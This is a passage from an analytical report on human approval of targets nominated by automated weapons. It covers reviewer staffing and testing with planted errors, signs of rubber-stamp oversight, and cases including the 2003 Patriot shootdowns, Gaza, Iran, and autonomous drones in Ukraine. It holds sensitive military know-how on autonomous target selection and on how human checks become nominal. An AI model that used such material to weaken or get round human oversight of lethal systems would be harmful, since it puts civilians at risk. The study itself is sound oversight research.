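Tick boxes take a few seconds and are easy to count, but people tick them out of habit. Free text shows more of what the reviewer looked at. An inspector can learn more from "Dish folded, two men unloading sacks" than from "air-defence vehicle, 0.87". But typing for half a minute on each of 600 nominations a day takes five hours. Whichever format the post chooses, it should require the same for approvals and refusals, because tired people will approve if only a refusal needs a paragraph.

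### One reviewer or two

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer catches 60 of every 100 wrong nominations and refuses 5 of every 100 correct ones. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84 wrong nominations (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84) and refuse almost 10 correct ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, they catch 60, the same as one reviewer alone, at the staffing cost of two.

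People in pairs may also try less hard. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and believed that only the team's result would count found 25 per cent fewer failures individually than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Those who had a partner but expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their combined result was better than one person's.

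Letting checkers confer may not help either. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

The first checker can also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) studied people inspecting circuit boards. Gizmodo reported that they found fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. Whenever a munition nominates a target, the person reviewing the nomination is in roughly that position, even if no one else is involved.

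A post that uses two reviewers should therefore hide each reviewer's answer from the other and score them separately. It should also give them different evidence where it can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93 because they missed different ones. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when checkers pool their findings. For the munition, the second reviewer might watch the drone video while the first studies the still image. If the post cannot do this for every nomination, it could save the second reviewer for cases with civilians nearby.

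### How many people the step needs

As an illustration, suppose a control post receives 600 nominations a day from many munitions. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 100 hours in total, so the post would need 17 people if each can review for six hours a day. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take 3.3 hours, and one person could do them.

| Illustrative arrangement for 600 nominations a day | Reviewer-hours a day | People needed |
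|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 20 seconds each | 3.3 | 1 |
| One reviewer, 10 minutes each | 100 | 17 |
| The same, with everyone off two days in seven | 100 | 24 |
| Two independent reviewers, 10 minutes each, no days off | 200 | 34 |

An army therefore sets review time mostly by choosing crew size. With one reviewer at this post, a review can last only 36 seconds on average, even if the army's manual calls for careful judgement.

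These numbers apply only if work arrives evenly. If half of the nominations come in the four hours after dawn, the post has 50 hours of work to do in those four hours and needs 13 people working at once.

Six hours of review a day may also be too much. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, though it adds that little is known about how performance changes over time. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, cites a study in which screeners began to miss more after ten minutes if their workload was high. Reviewing a nomination every 20 seconds is a lot like screening bags, so the one-person post probably needs a second person to give the first some rest. The comparison does not fit a reviewer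 who spends ten minutes on one vehicle and telephones a village about it.

Suppose the army can spare only five reviewers, with 30 hours between them. That is enough for 180 ten-minute reviews, and the other 420 nominations must lapse. The planners can make better use of those 30 hours by raising the cut-off score, narrowing the search area or putting the most urgent nominations first. A post should forbid in advance any attempt to clear the queue by cutting each review to three minutes, because its reviewers will be under most pressure to do this on their busiest days.

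Real volumes can be larger. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera feeds, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours, or 67 people working 30 hours a week, although many of those assets will never be nominated for attack. The article recommends reserving case-by-case authorisation for slow, high-stakes decisions. This would make the staffing possible but leave faster attacks to some other form of control.

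### Why the approval rate says little

Adding time and reviewers is worthwhile only if the reviewers then refuse more of the wrong targets. Suppose 60 of the 600 nominations (10 per cent) are wrong, and reviewers refuse 27 of the 540 correct ones (5 per cent). If they catch 20 per cent of the wrong nominations, they stop 12, pass 48 and approve 561 nominations in total (93.5 per cent). If they catch 80 per cent, they stop 48, pass 12 and approve 525 in total (87.5 per cent).

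So the first post approves four times as many wrong targets, although the approval rates differ by only six percentage points. Even if the catch rate rose from zero to 100 per cent, the approval rate would fall only from 95.5 to 85.5 per cent, because most nominations are correct.

The same approval rate can also come from very different posts:

| Illustrative post, 600 nominations a day | Approval rate | Wrong targets approved |
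|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong; reviewers catch 20% of them and refuse 5% of correct ones | 93.5% | 48 |
| 2% wrong; reviewers catch 80% and refuse 5% of correct ones | 93.5% | 2 or 3 |
| 10% wrong; reviewers catch 80% and refuse 5% of correct ones | 87.5% | 12 |
| 10% wrong; reviewers refuse one nomination in eight at random | 87.5% | 52 or 53 |

Reviewers who turn down one nomination in eight may be careful, or they may be refusing at random. To tell the difference, a general needs to know how many nominations were wrong and which ones the reviewers refused.

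Following up results provides some of this information. A second drone can film what a strike hit, and somebody can look again at vehicles the reviewers refused to approve as targets. The record will have gaps, because a burnt-out wreck may be hard to identify and nobody may reach the site. It also arrives after people have died. A post can learn more, and sooner, from test nominations whose correct answers are already known.

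### Testing with planted errors

Airports have tested screeners this way for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to test the people who review AI agents' work, and says nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers.

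Staff at a control post could test a reviewer by inserting a picture of a lorry labelled "air-defence vehicle, 0.87" among the day's nominations and seeing whether the reviewer refuses it. Engineers would first have to ensure that approving a planted nomination can never launch a weapon.

If reviewers catch all 14 of 14 planted errors, the result supports a true catch rate above 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At a true rate of 80 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.8^14, or about 4.4 per cent, and at lower rates it would be smaller. Thirteen out of 13 would not be enough, because the chance would be 5.5 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent threshold. If the reviewers miss one error, they need 21 out of 22 to support the same claim. To support a catch rate above 90 per cent, they need 29 out of 29.

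The post has to fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps testing until somebody catches 14 errors in a row, somebody eventually will. If 17 reviewers with a true catch rate of exactly 80 per cent each take the test once, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors will get all 14 right less than a quarter of the time, so one miss is a reason to test further but is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the reviewer is any good.

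Fourteen tests spread over 17 people give some information about the post but almost none about each person. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 images on average. The airport's system aimed to plant images in 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, each reviewer at the 17-person post would get about one planted error a day and would need more than three months to complete 100 tests.

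A reviewer who refuses every nomination would catch every planted error. The test therefore also needs nominations known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse them. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

Crews may learn to recognise the tests, and then look for signs of a planted image instead of looking for lorries. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged that 34 per cent contained visible artefacts or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Most of the flawed images were ones in which the software had placed the weapon among loose items in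 a tray. 65 per cent of all such tray images were flawed, compared with 8 per cent of those in which it had placed the weapon in a bag. Careful construction can therefore probably remove many of the clues.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied did better on planted images than in covert tests, where auditors tried to smuggle real items through and the screeners caught 79 per cent. Those who scored well on one tended to score well on the other, so the planted images were useful for comparing people, but they overstated how many real threats people would find. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 per cent of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55 per cent of errors of four points, which suggests that the choice of planted errors can largely determine the score. Catching 14 out of 14 obvious lorries is therefore not good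 evidence of a high catch rate for less obvious errors.

The hardest errors to catch may be omissions. Litvak planted errors in papers to test AI systems. Every system missed the same seven, and in all seven he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better, but they face the same difficulty because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Testers should therefore sometimes plant a nomination that has a correct label but leaves out a fact, such as last night's report that families had returned to the farm.

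The best planted errors would be ones the software produced. Testers can reuse past nominations that turned out to be wrong, or park a trailer under a tarpaulin on a training range and wait for the munition to nominate it. A decoy costs more than an edited picture, but it shows the reviewer whatever caused the software's mistake.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones and planted errors make errors less rare. A crew that sees a planted error every day may stay more alert than a crew that sees a real error once a month, so its catch rate could fall if the tests stopped. Buser and colleagues mention another risk, that baggage screeners who see threats only in tests will assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it contains no planted image. The post should therefore reveal a test only after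 the reviewer has given his final answer.

### Signs that approval has become nominal

Between tests, a post can watch for signs that its reviewers have stopped exercising judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while weakening actual control. It suggests monitoring the quality of overrides, how often reviewers refer cases upwards, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

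Review time that does not vary with difficulty is one sign that a reviewer is not examining the targets. A reviewer who spends 22 seconds on both a launcher on open ground and a blurred shape beside a clinic is probably not examining either. Someone other than the reviewer has to grade the difficulty, for instance by image quality and distance from buildings. A long minimum review time can hide this sign. If the controls stay locked for 60 seconds, a person who decides in five seconds and one who needs 50 will both finish at 60.

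Average review times can also hide cursory reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software marks job applicants green, amber or red. She is trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though she clicked to reject them. Someone reviewing a munition's nominations might likewise spend ten minutes on one that scores 0.8 and two seconds on one that scores 0.97. The average would look respectable, so the post should compare review times at each score level.

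A refusal rate near zero can also be a warning sign, but judging it requires an estimate of how many nominations were wrong. If reviewers refuse 3 of 600 nominations and 60 were wrong, they caught at most 5 per cent of the errors. If only 3 were wrong, they may have caught them all.

Comparing the reviewer's text with the nomination makes it easy to detect reasons copied from the machine. A short reason may be adequate for an obvious launcher. It is more worrying if, for weeks, no reason mentions anything that was not already on the screen, because then the independent evidence is either not reaching reviewers or not being used.

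All of these signs will become unreliable once reviewers are required to produce them. Reviewers who must refuse 5 per cent of nominations can pick them at random, and those who must vary their wording can do so without checking any more carefully. Planted errors are harder to catch without checking the nominations, provided the crew can't recognise them as planted. The post should also decide, before the first nomination arrives, how low the catch rate may fall before it stops approving attacks, because almost any figure will seem good enough once the queue is long and the commander is waiting.

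## Human authorisation in recent wars

In a real war, nobody plants errors to test whether the person approving an attack catches them, so outsiders have to judge how approval worked from inquiries, wreckage, leaks and official statements, which vary a lot in quality. The best evidence comes from the oldest case, two mistaken shootdowns in 2003. They killed allied aircrew, so the British and US governments had a strong reason to investigate, and they could question the soldiers who fired.

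### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq it destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes Patriot's operation using Boyd's four stages.

The radar detects and classifies an object. People add outside information and judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. A switch sets the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless he stops it. He can still abort the missile in flight. The same soldier may therefore be authorising attacks or supervising them, depending on the mode.

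The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for the battery. The aircraft's transponder did not respond to an electronic query. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

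The system had observed the aircraft correctly but misclassified it. Its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The crew had few means of correcting the label. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. It also lacked the codes for an unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault unknown to the aircrew.

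The transponder query was a weak second source, because an aircraft's failure to reply was poor evidence that it was an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If friendly aircraft failed to answer one query in 20 (an invented figure), there would still be more than 200 silent friendly flights for every enemy missile. Only the flight path could then distinguish those aircraft from missiles, and the criteria for classifying flight paths were too loose.

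The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, since the British inquiry concluded that the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder, which the British inquiry listed as one of eight contributory factors. Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries can be right, since a crew can follow rules that make no allowance for the system mislabelling an aircraft.

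It is less clear whether the crew authorised this attack or failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they authorised it. Hawley implies that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls their operating protocol "largely automatic". In either case, the crew had a minute to decide and the same symbol to judge by.

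After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed on the F/A-18.

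The officer had authorised an attack without intending to. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human step to prevent another mistake, but used a control that already had a different purpose. An approval key needs to have only one function, and the person pressing it needs to know what will happen.

An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch, which Hawley considers a judgement made with hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action.

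It is unclear what error the Patriot system made. Hawley wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that it had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in his later account the track had no object behind it. A person would need different information to catch a misclassified aircraft, which is a failure of orientation, than to catch a false track, which is a failure of observation.

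The Air Force then took over all authority to fire, and Patriot units could engage only with specific approval from its controllers, who had a wider view of the airspace. The controllers were the people best placed to authorise an engagement, but Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this kind of approval to be practical. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, so the new arrangement was never tested.

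Patriot did well in 2003 at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. Two of the 11 US engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but a slower system might have let some of the missiles through. The board still recommended more operator control, because future wars would put missiles and aircraft in the same airspace.

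Hawley is more doubtful about what operators can do. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having someone at the console. Operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the war, but Hawley found that operator training never covered it, so crews had no particular reason to distrust the system's classifications. The Army later taught operators to question them, but similar mistakes recurred in tests when events did not follow the test script.

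*Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, using four cases that include the Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes*. That explanation fits the Tornado shootdown well, because the broad criteria were in the computer before the Patriot crew arrived in Kuwait, and the crew had a minute to notice that the criteria were wrong.

### Target nomination in Gaza and Iran

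Accounts differ on what the Israeli army's targeting software did in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

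The Israeli military describes a different division of labour. According to Outlook India (2026), the military says that its data tools help analysts cross-reference information, but that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

Both accounts include a person who approves each target, so a log naming the officer who approved each attack would fit either. They differ over who did the orienting. According to Abraham's sources, the software did nearly all of it and the officer confirmed one fact, while according to the military, analysts did it with the software's help. Twenty seconds could be enough for an officer who is reading the conclusion of an analyst's two hours of work, but without that work the officer has no basis for approving anything. To establish which account is right, an inquiry would need to know how long analysts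 spent on each name, what they consulted besides the software, and how many names they rejected.

If the anonymous officers are right, the check they describe could have caught very few mistakes. If a list of 1,000 names included 100 wrong ones, and five of those belonged to women, an officer who checked only the target's sex would catch those five and approve the other 95. Giving him two minutes for the same check would not help him catch more.

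The 10 per cent figure refers to wrong names on a list, and the army may not have attacked everybody on it. Someone wrongly listed might have had a loose link to an armed group or none at all. The figure also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people the software had marked correctly.

People are harder to verify as targets than vehicles. The operator of the loitering munition can look for a launcher's radar dish, but a reviewer cannot tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. The reviewer has to rely on intelligence about his calls, movements and contacts, much of which the software may already have used to mark him. An independent second source may be rare.

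Outsiders can't easily test either side's account. Anonymous officers can describe what happened on a shift, but they may have seen only one unit or one phase of the war. An army's spokesmen know the written procedure and have an interest in saying that soldiers follow it. The Cipher Brief treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed. The officers' testimony makes that plausible, but it can't show how widespread rubber-stamping was.

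There is even less public evidence about human review in the US strikes on Iran in early 2026. The press reported that AI models helped to recommend targets and sped up the strikes. The faster pace does not necessarily mean that approvals were hastier, since commanders could have as much time for each final decision as before if software takes over the searching and paperwork. But they could also be approving targets that nobody has examined. Determining which happened would require knowing how much time passed between nomination and approval, and what the approving officer could open and read in that time.

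The outdated intelligence behind the apparent strike on the girls' school in Minab is evidence against using AI to nominate targets only if software proposed this one. An approver has no reason to be suspicious when the building, coordinates and label he sees all agree. He needs to know when somebody last confirmed how people use the building. A nomination that showed this date, and expired if the date was too old, would give him a reason to question the target, whether a person or a machine had proposed it.

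### Ukraine: too many targets and too few people

The Ukrainian system Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but it does not fire weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, people validate its targets and allocate scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter for human judgement. But AI and cheap drones have cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from days to minutes. Front-line units also have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, so reviewers are hard to spare. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week.

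The article presents rubber-stamping by exhausted officers as a danger but does not show that Ukrainian officers do it. Nominal approval would also be hard to detect in Ukraine. An army with more targets than munitions leaves many nominated targets unattacked, so a low approval rate may reflect a shortage of drones rather than careful review.

Jamming can cut the operator off from a drone in the middle of an attack, so engineers on both sides have developed software that completes the attack without him. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the New York Times, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and need no operator in the final stage. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) adds that both armies use drones that sometimes carry out the last seconds of an attack alone.

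In the usual version, the operator flies the drone, picks out a vehicle through its camera and locks the software onto it. This may be the best-informed authorisation in any of these wars, because the operator has seen the road on the way in and has found the target himself rather than confirming a machine's label. But after locking on, he loses the chance to change his mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. If the driver climbs out with his hands up in that time, the operator cannot call off the attack and may not even see him surrender.

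Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. The operator authorises the flight, but software may then choose a target he has never seen. This seems to have been uncommon up to the summer of 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation into a Russian strike, notes that armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that operators had already chosen.

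An earlier exception may have occurred near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. A June 2026 report claimed that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" there and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

Interceptors, which destroy attacking drones in the air, provide the best case for doing without human authorisation. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as needing no approval for each engagement, and argues that requiring one during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. But according to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry in June described a new generation of interceptors whose operators select the target and give the order to engage, after which the drone completes the interception itself.

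The argument is convincing when only enemy drones are flying. But Patriot crews also had a defensive task and very little time, and mistaken engagements killed friendly aircrew. The risk of dropping human approval depends on what else is flying nearby and how well the interceptor can recognise it.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, among them a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times and reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that people sent the drone to the station and software then chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks.

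Meduza reports that the drones investigators recovered had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain along the route and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

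Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the public depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of it. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but they don't show that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might simply fly a programmed route to a fixed point. The computer shows that the drone could have run recognition software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product.

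The investigators also rely on other drones of the same type to infer what the one that killed the three civilians did. Journalists saw and photographed two unexploded drones, but Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. The inference is reasonable, but it comes from one party to the war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as saying that if the findings are confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

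Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) can hide how much people decided. Somebody in the Russian forces chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Whether that was lawful depends largely on whether the station was a military objective and on how much civilian harm the planners expected, and the software settled neither question. If the drone had needed approval for the target it nominated, "propane tank", an officer working for the same commander would presumably have given it, since the purpose of the flight was to blow up the station.

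The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there, so the deaths may not have resulted from the choice of the tanks as a target. In Boyd's terms, the failure was in acting, or in observing the wall, and a person who had approved the target a minute earlier could not have prevented it. A person with a live picture and the controls might have steered clear of the wall, or turned away on seeing a young woman running. But the drone had no radio link, so nobody could see what was in front of it or steer it.

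### Comparing the cases

| Case | Observing and orienting | Deciding | Acting | Time for the person | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The system tracked the aircraft and labelled it a missile; the crew had no wider air picture | The crew fired, or let the system fire | Patriot missile | About one minute | Which mode the battery was in |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The system reported a missile, apparently where there was none | An officer readied the launchers and so triggered an attack by accident | The missile's seeker found the aircraft | Unclear | Whether the system tracked the aircraft or nothing |
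| Gaza | Software marked suspects, or analysts identified them with its help | Officers approved | The military carried out the strikes | About 20 seconds, according to anonymous officers | Records of what analysts checked |
| Iran, 2026 | Software reportedly helped to recommend targets | People approved, at least at Minab | US forces carried out the strikes | Unclear | What software contributed to any one strike |
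| Lock-on drones in Ukraine | The operator, through the drone's camera | The operator | Software, in the last seconds | Until lock-on | How often software chooses a target itself |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Software apparently recognised objects at the station | People chose the station; software apparently chose the tanks | Software steered the drone into a wall | None once the drone was on its way | Wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians |

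These cases can show how authorisation fails. In the Tornado case, the person had too little time and no other source of information. In the F/A-18 case, the officer did not know what his order would do. At Minab, the approvers worked from old information. One well-documented failure shows that such a failure can happen, so the Patriot inquiries are valuable even though the software is more than 20 years old.

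These cases, like that of the *Vincennes*, cannot show how often approval works, because a correct refusal leads to no inquiry. Part of the record of the failures is also secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and some of what the public knows about the Army's own inquiries comes from phrases that Hawley was able to quote.

A comparison with attacks planned without machines is also missing, and if armies published one, it would need careful interpretation. A staff working by hand might plan 100 attacks a week, of which 8 per cent hit the wrong target, and with new software plan 400, of which 5 per cent do. A general could truthfully cite the fall of more than a third in the error rate, and a critic the rise in wrong attacks from eight to 20 a week. Neither figure would measure what the approving officers contributed, because they approved the attacks in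 both periods.

Testers could measure that contribution by planting errors. The Patriot crews would have been good subjects for such a trial, because operational tests had already produced the kind of false label that later led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

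## Human decisions made before launch or during the attack

An army that cannot staff an approval step, or does not trust it, can involve people at two other points. Before launch, planners can decide what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. During the attack, a supervisor can watch the weapon and stop it if something looks wrong.

The usual argument for removing human approval is that it takes too long. Software can match a target in a second, while a careful person needs a minute, so a person at the decision stage slows the whole cycle to human speed. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by Air University, raises the concern that combat may move faster than people can react. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that training can speed up practised responses, including some ethical ones, but not slow, reflective reasoning. If she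 is right, an army that rushes its approvers will get practised responses from them instead of considered judgement.

### Ship defence and the cost of waiting

Approval delays an attack only if the review takes longer than the machine would have waited anyway. Phalanx, the US Navy's shipboard gun for shooting down incoming missiles, is a good test of this. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted it. During an engagement, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without an operator's input.

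Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and that the ship's gun can hit it from 1.5 kilometres. The gun can't usefully fire for the first 45 seconds, so an officer who approves within that time doesn't delay its fire. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, he has 15 seconds. If four of these faster missiles arrive together, he has less than four seconds for each.

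The objection therefore holds for fast missiles, especially several at once. It is much weaker for the loitering munition, which can circle for an hour above a launcher that stays in place all afternoon. A queue of target nominations would also cause delay, but the army could shorten it by adding reviewers.

The case for letting Phalanx fire without approval rests on both the short warning and the setting. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. An officer who approved each engagement would usually see the same radar track the gun uses and have little to add. The *Vincennes* was also defending itself at sea, but under an airline route, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had thousands of friendly flights overhead for every enemy missile. Whether a gun can safely fire without approval therefore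 depends on both the gun and what else is nearby that day.

On a ship, an officer has to judge when to switch the gun to automatic mode. If he leaves it on while a friendly helicopter is returning, he has made the important mistake before the gun detects anything. He can take minutes over this decision, and he may know things that the gun's radar can't detect, such as the helicopter's schedule.

### What a supervisor can stop

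Supervision and authorisation differ most when the person runs out of time. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks, of which 10 are wrong, and one person has time to examine 60 of them, including 6 of the wrong ones, and catches all 6. If each attack needs her approval, the other 40 do not happen, so the force makes no wrong attacks but loses 36 correct ones. If she is only supervising, those 40 go ahead, 36 of them correct and 4 wrong.

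In this example, supervision adds nine correct attacks for every wrong one. A captain facing nine real missiles and one false radar track over empty sea would accept that ratio. A commander attacking vehicles near villages might not, because the one wrong attack could kill a family and the attacks on the nine launchers could perhaps wait.

A supervisor also needs a live picture, a working link and enough time to use them. The loitering munition's dive might last 15 seconds. If she takes five seconds to understand what she sees and two to press the button, and the signal takes one more to arrive, she can stop the attack only if the problem appears in the first seven seconds of the dive. There must also be somewhere harmless for the munition to go once she has stopped the attack.

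Jamming makes supervision harder. If the munition continues its attack when it loses its link, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming it, but if it breaks off, jamming protects the launcher. Planners have to choose between these responses before take-off, so even supervision depends partly on a decision made in advance.

Some machines are too slow for people to supervise well. Devitt's example is underwater vehicles that cross deep ocean at a few knots, where almost nothing happens and attention drifts. She suggests that such a vehicle could condense the uneventful hours and alert a person when it detects change or ambiguity. She cites the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance vessel that a person steers remotely when it has to avoid a collision. This works for events that the machine can recognise as unusual, but the munition would not alert anyone to a tractor that it had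 confidently labelled a launcher.

### Limits set before launch

Limits on target, place and time have broad support. In 2023 the government experts in Geneva concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants such limits and a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people directly.

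In the running example, limiting the search area reduces the risk of a false match. Suppose the planners remove the wait for approval, so that the munition attacks whatever it matches to its target. It searches 40 square kilometres containing 20 civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being mistaken for it. The chance that the software gets all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so the chance of at least one false match is about 33 per cent. In an area of 4 square kilometres with two such vehicles, that chance is about 4 per cent.

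Time matters because vehicles move. If two more civilian vehicles of this sort drive into the small area every hour, the risk grows:

| Search | Similar civilian vehicles encountered | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 40 square kilometres, no new arrivals | 20 | 33% |
| 4 square kilometres, no new arrivals | 2 | 4% |
| 4 square kilometres, after one hour | 4 | 8% |
| 4 square kilometres, after three hours | 8 | 15% |

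The software is equally accurate in every row, but a smaller area and a shorter search expose fewer civilian vehicles to it. If the planners search the whole 40 square kilometres as ten small areas, one after another, the total risk returns to 33 per cent. The small area is an improvement only if somebody has good grounds for thinking the launcher is there, which means a person or another sensor has already done much of the orienting.

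Suppose one launcher is in the area and the software recognises it 90 per cent of the time. In the large area, the software would average 0.9 correct matches and 0.4 false ones per search, so 69 per cent of its matches would be correct. In the small area, it would average 0.9 correct matches and 0.04 false ones, so 96 per cent would be correct. If no launcher is there, every match is false, however small the area.

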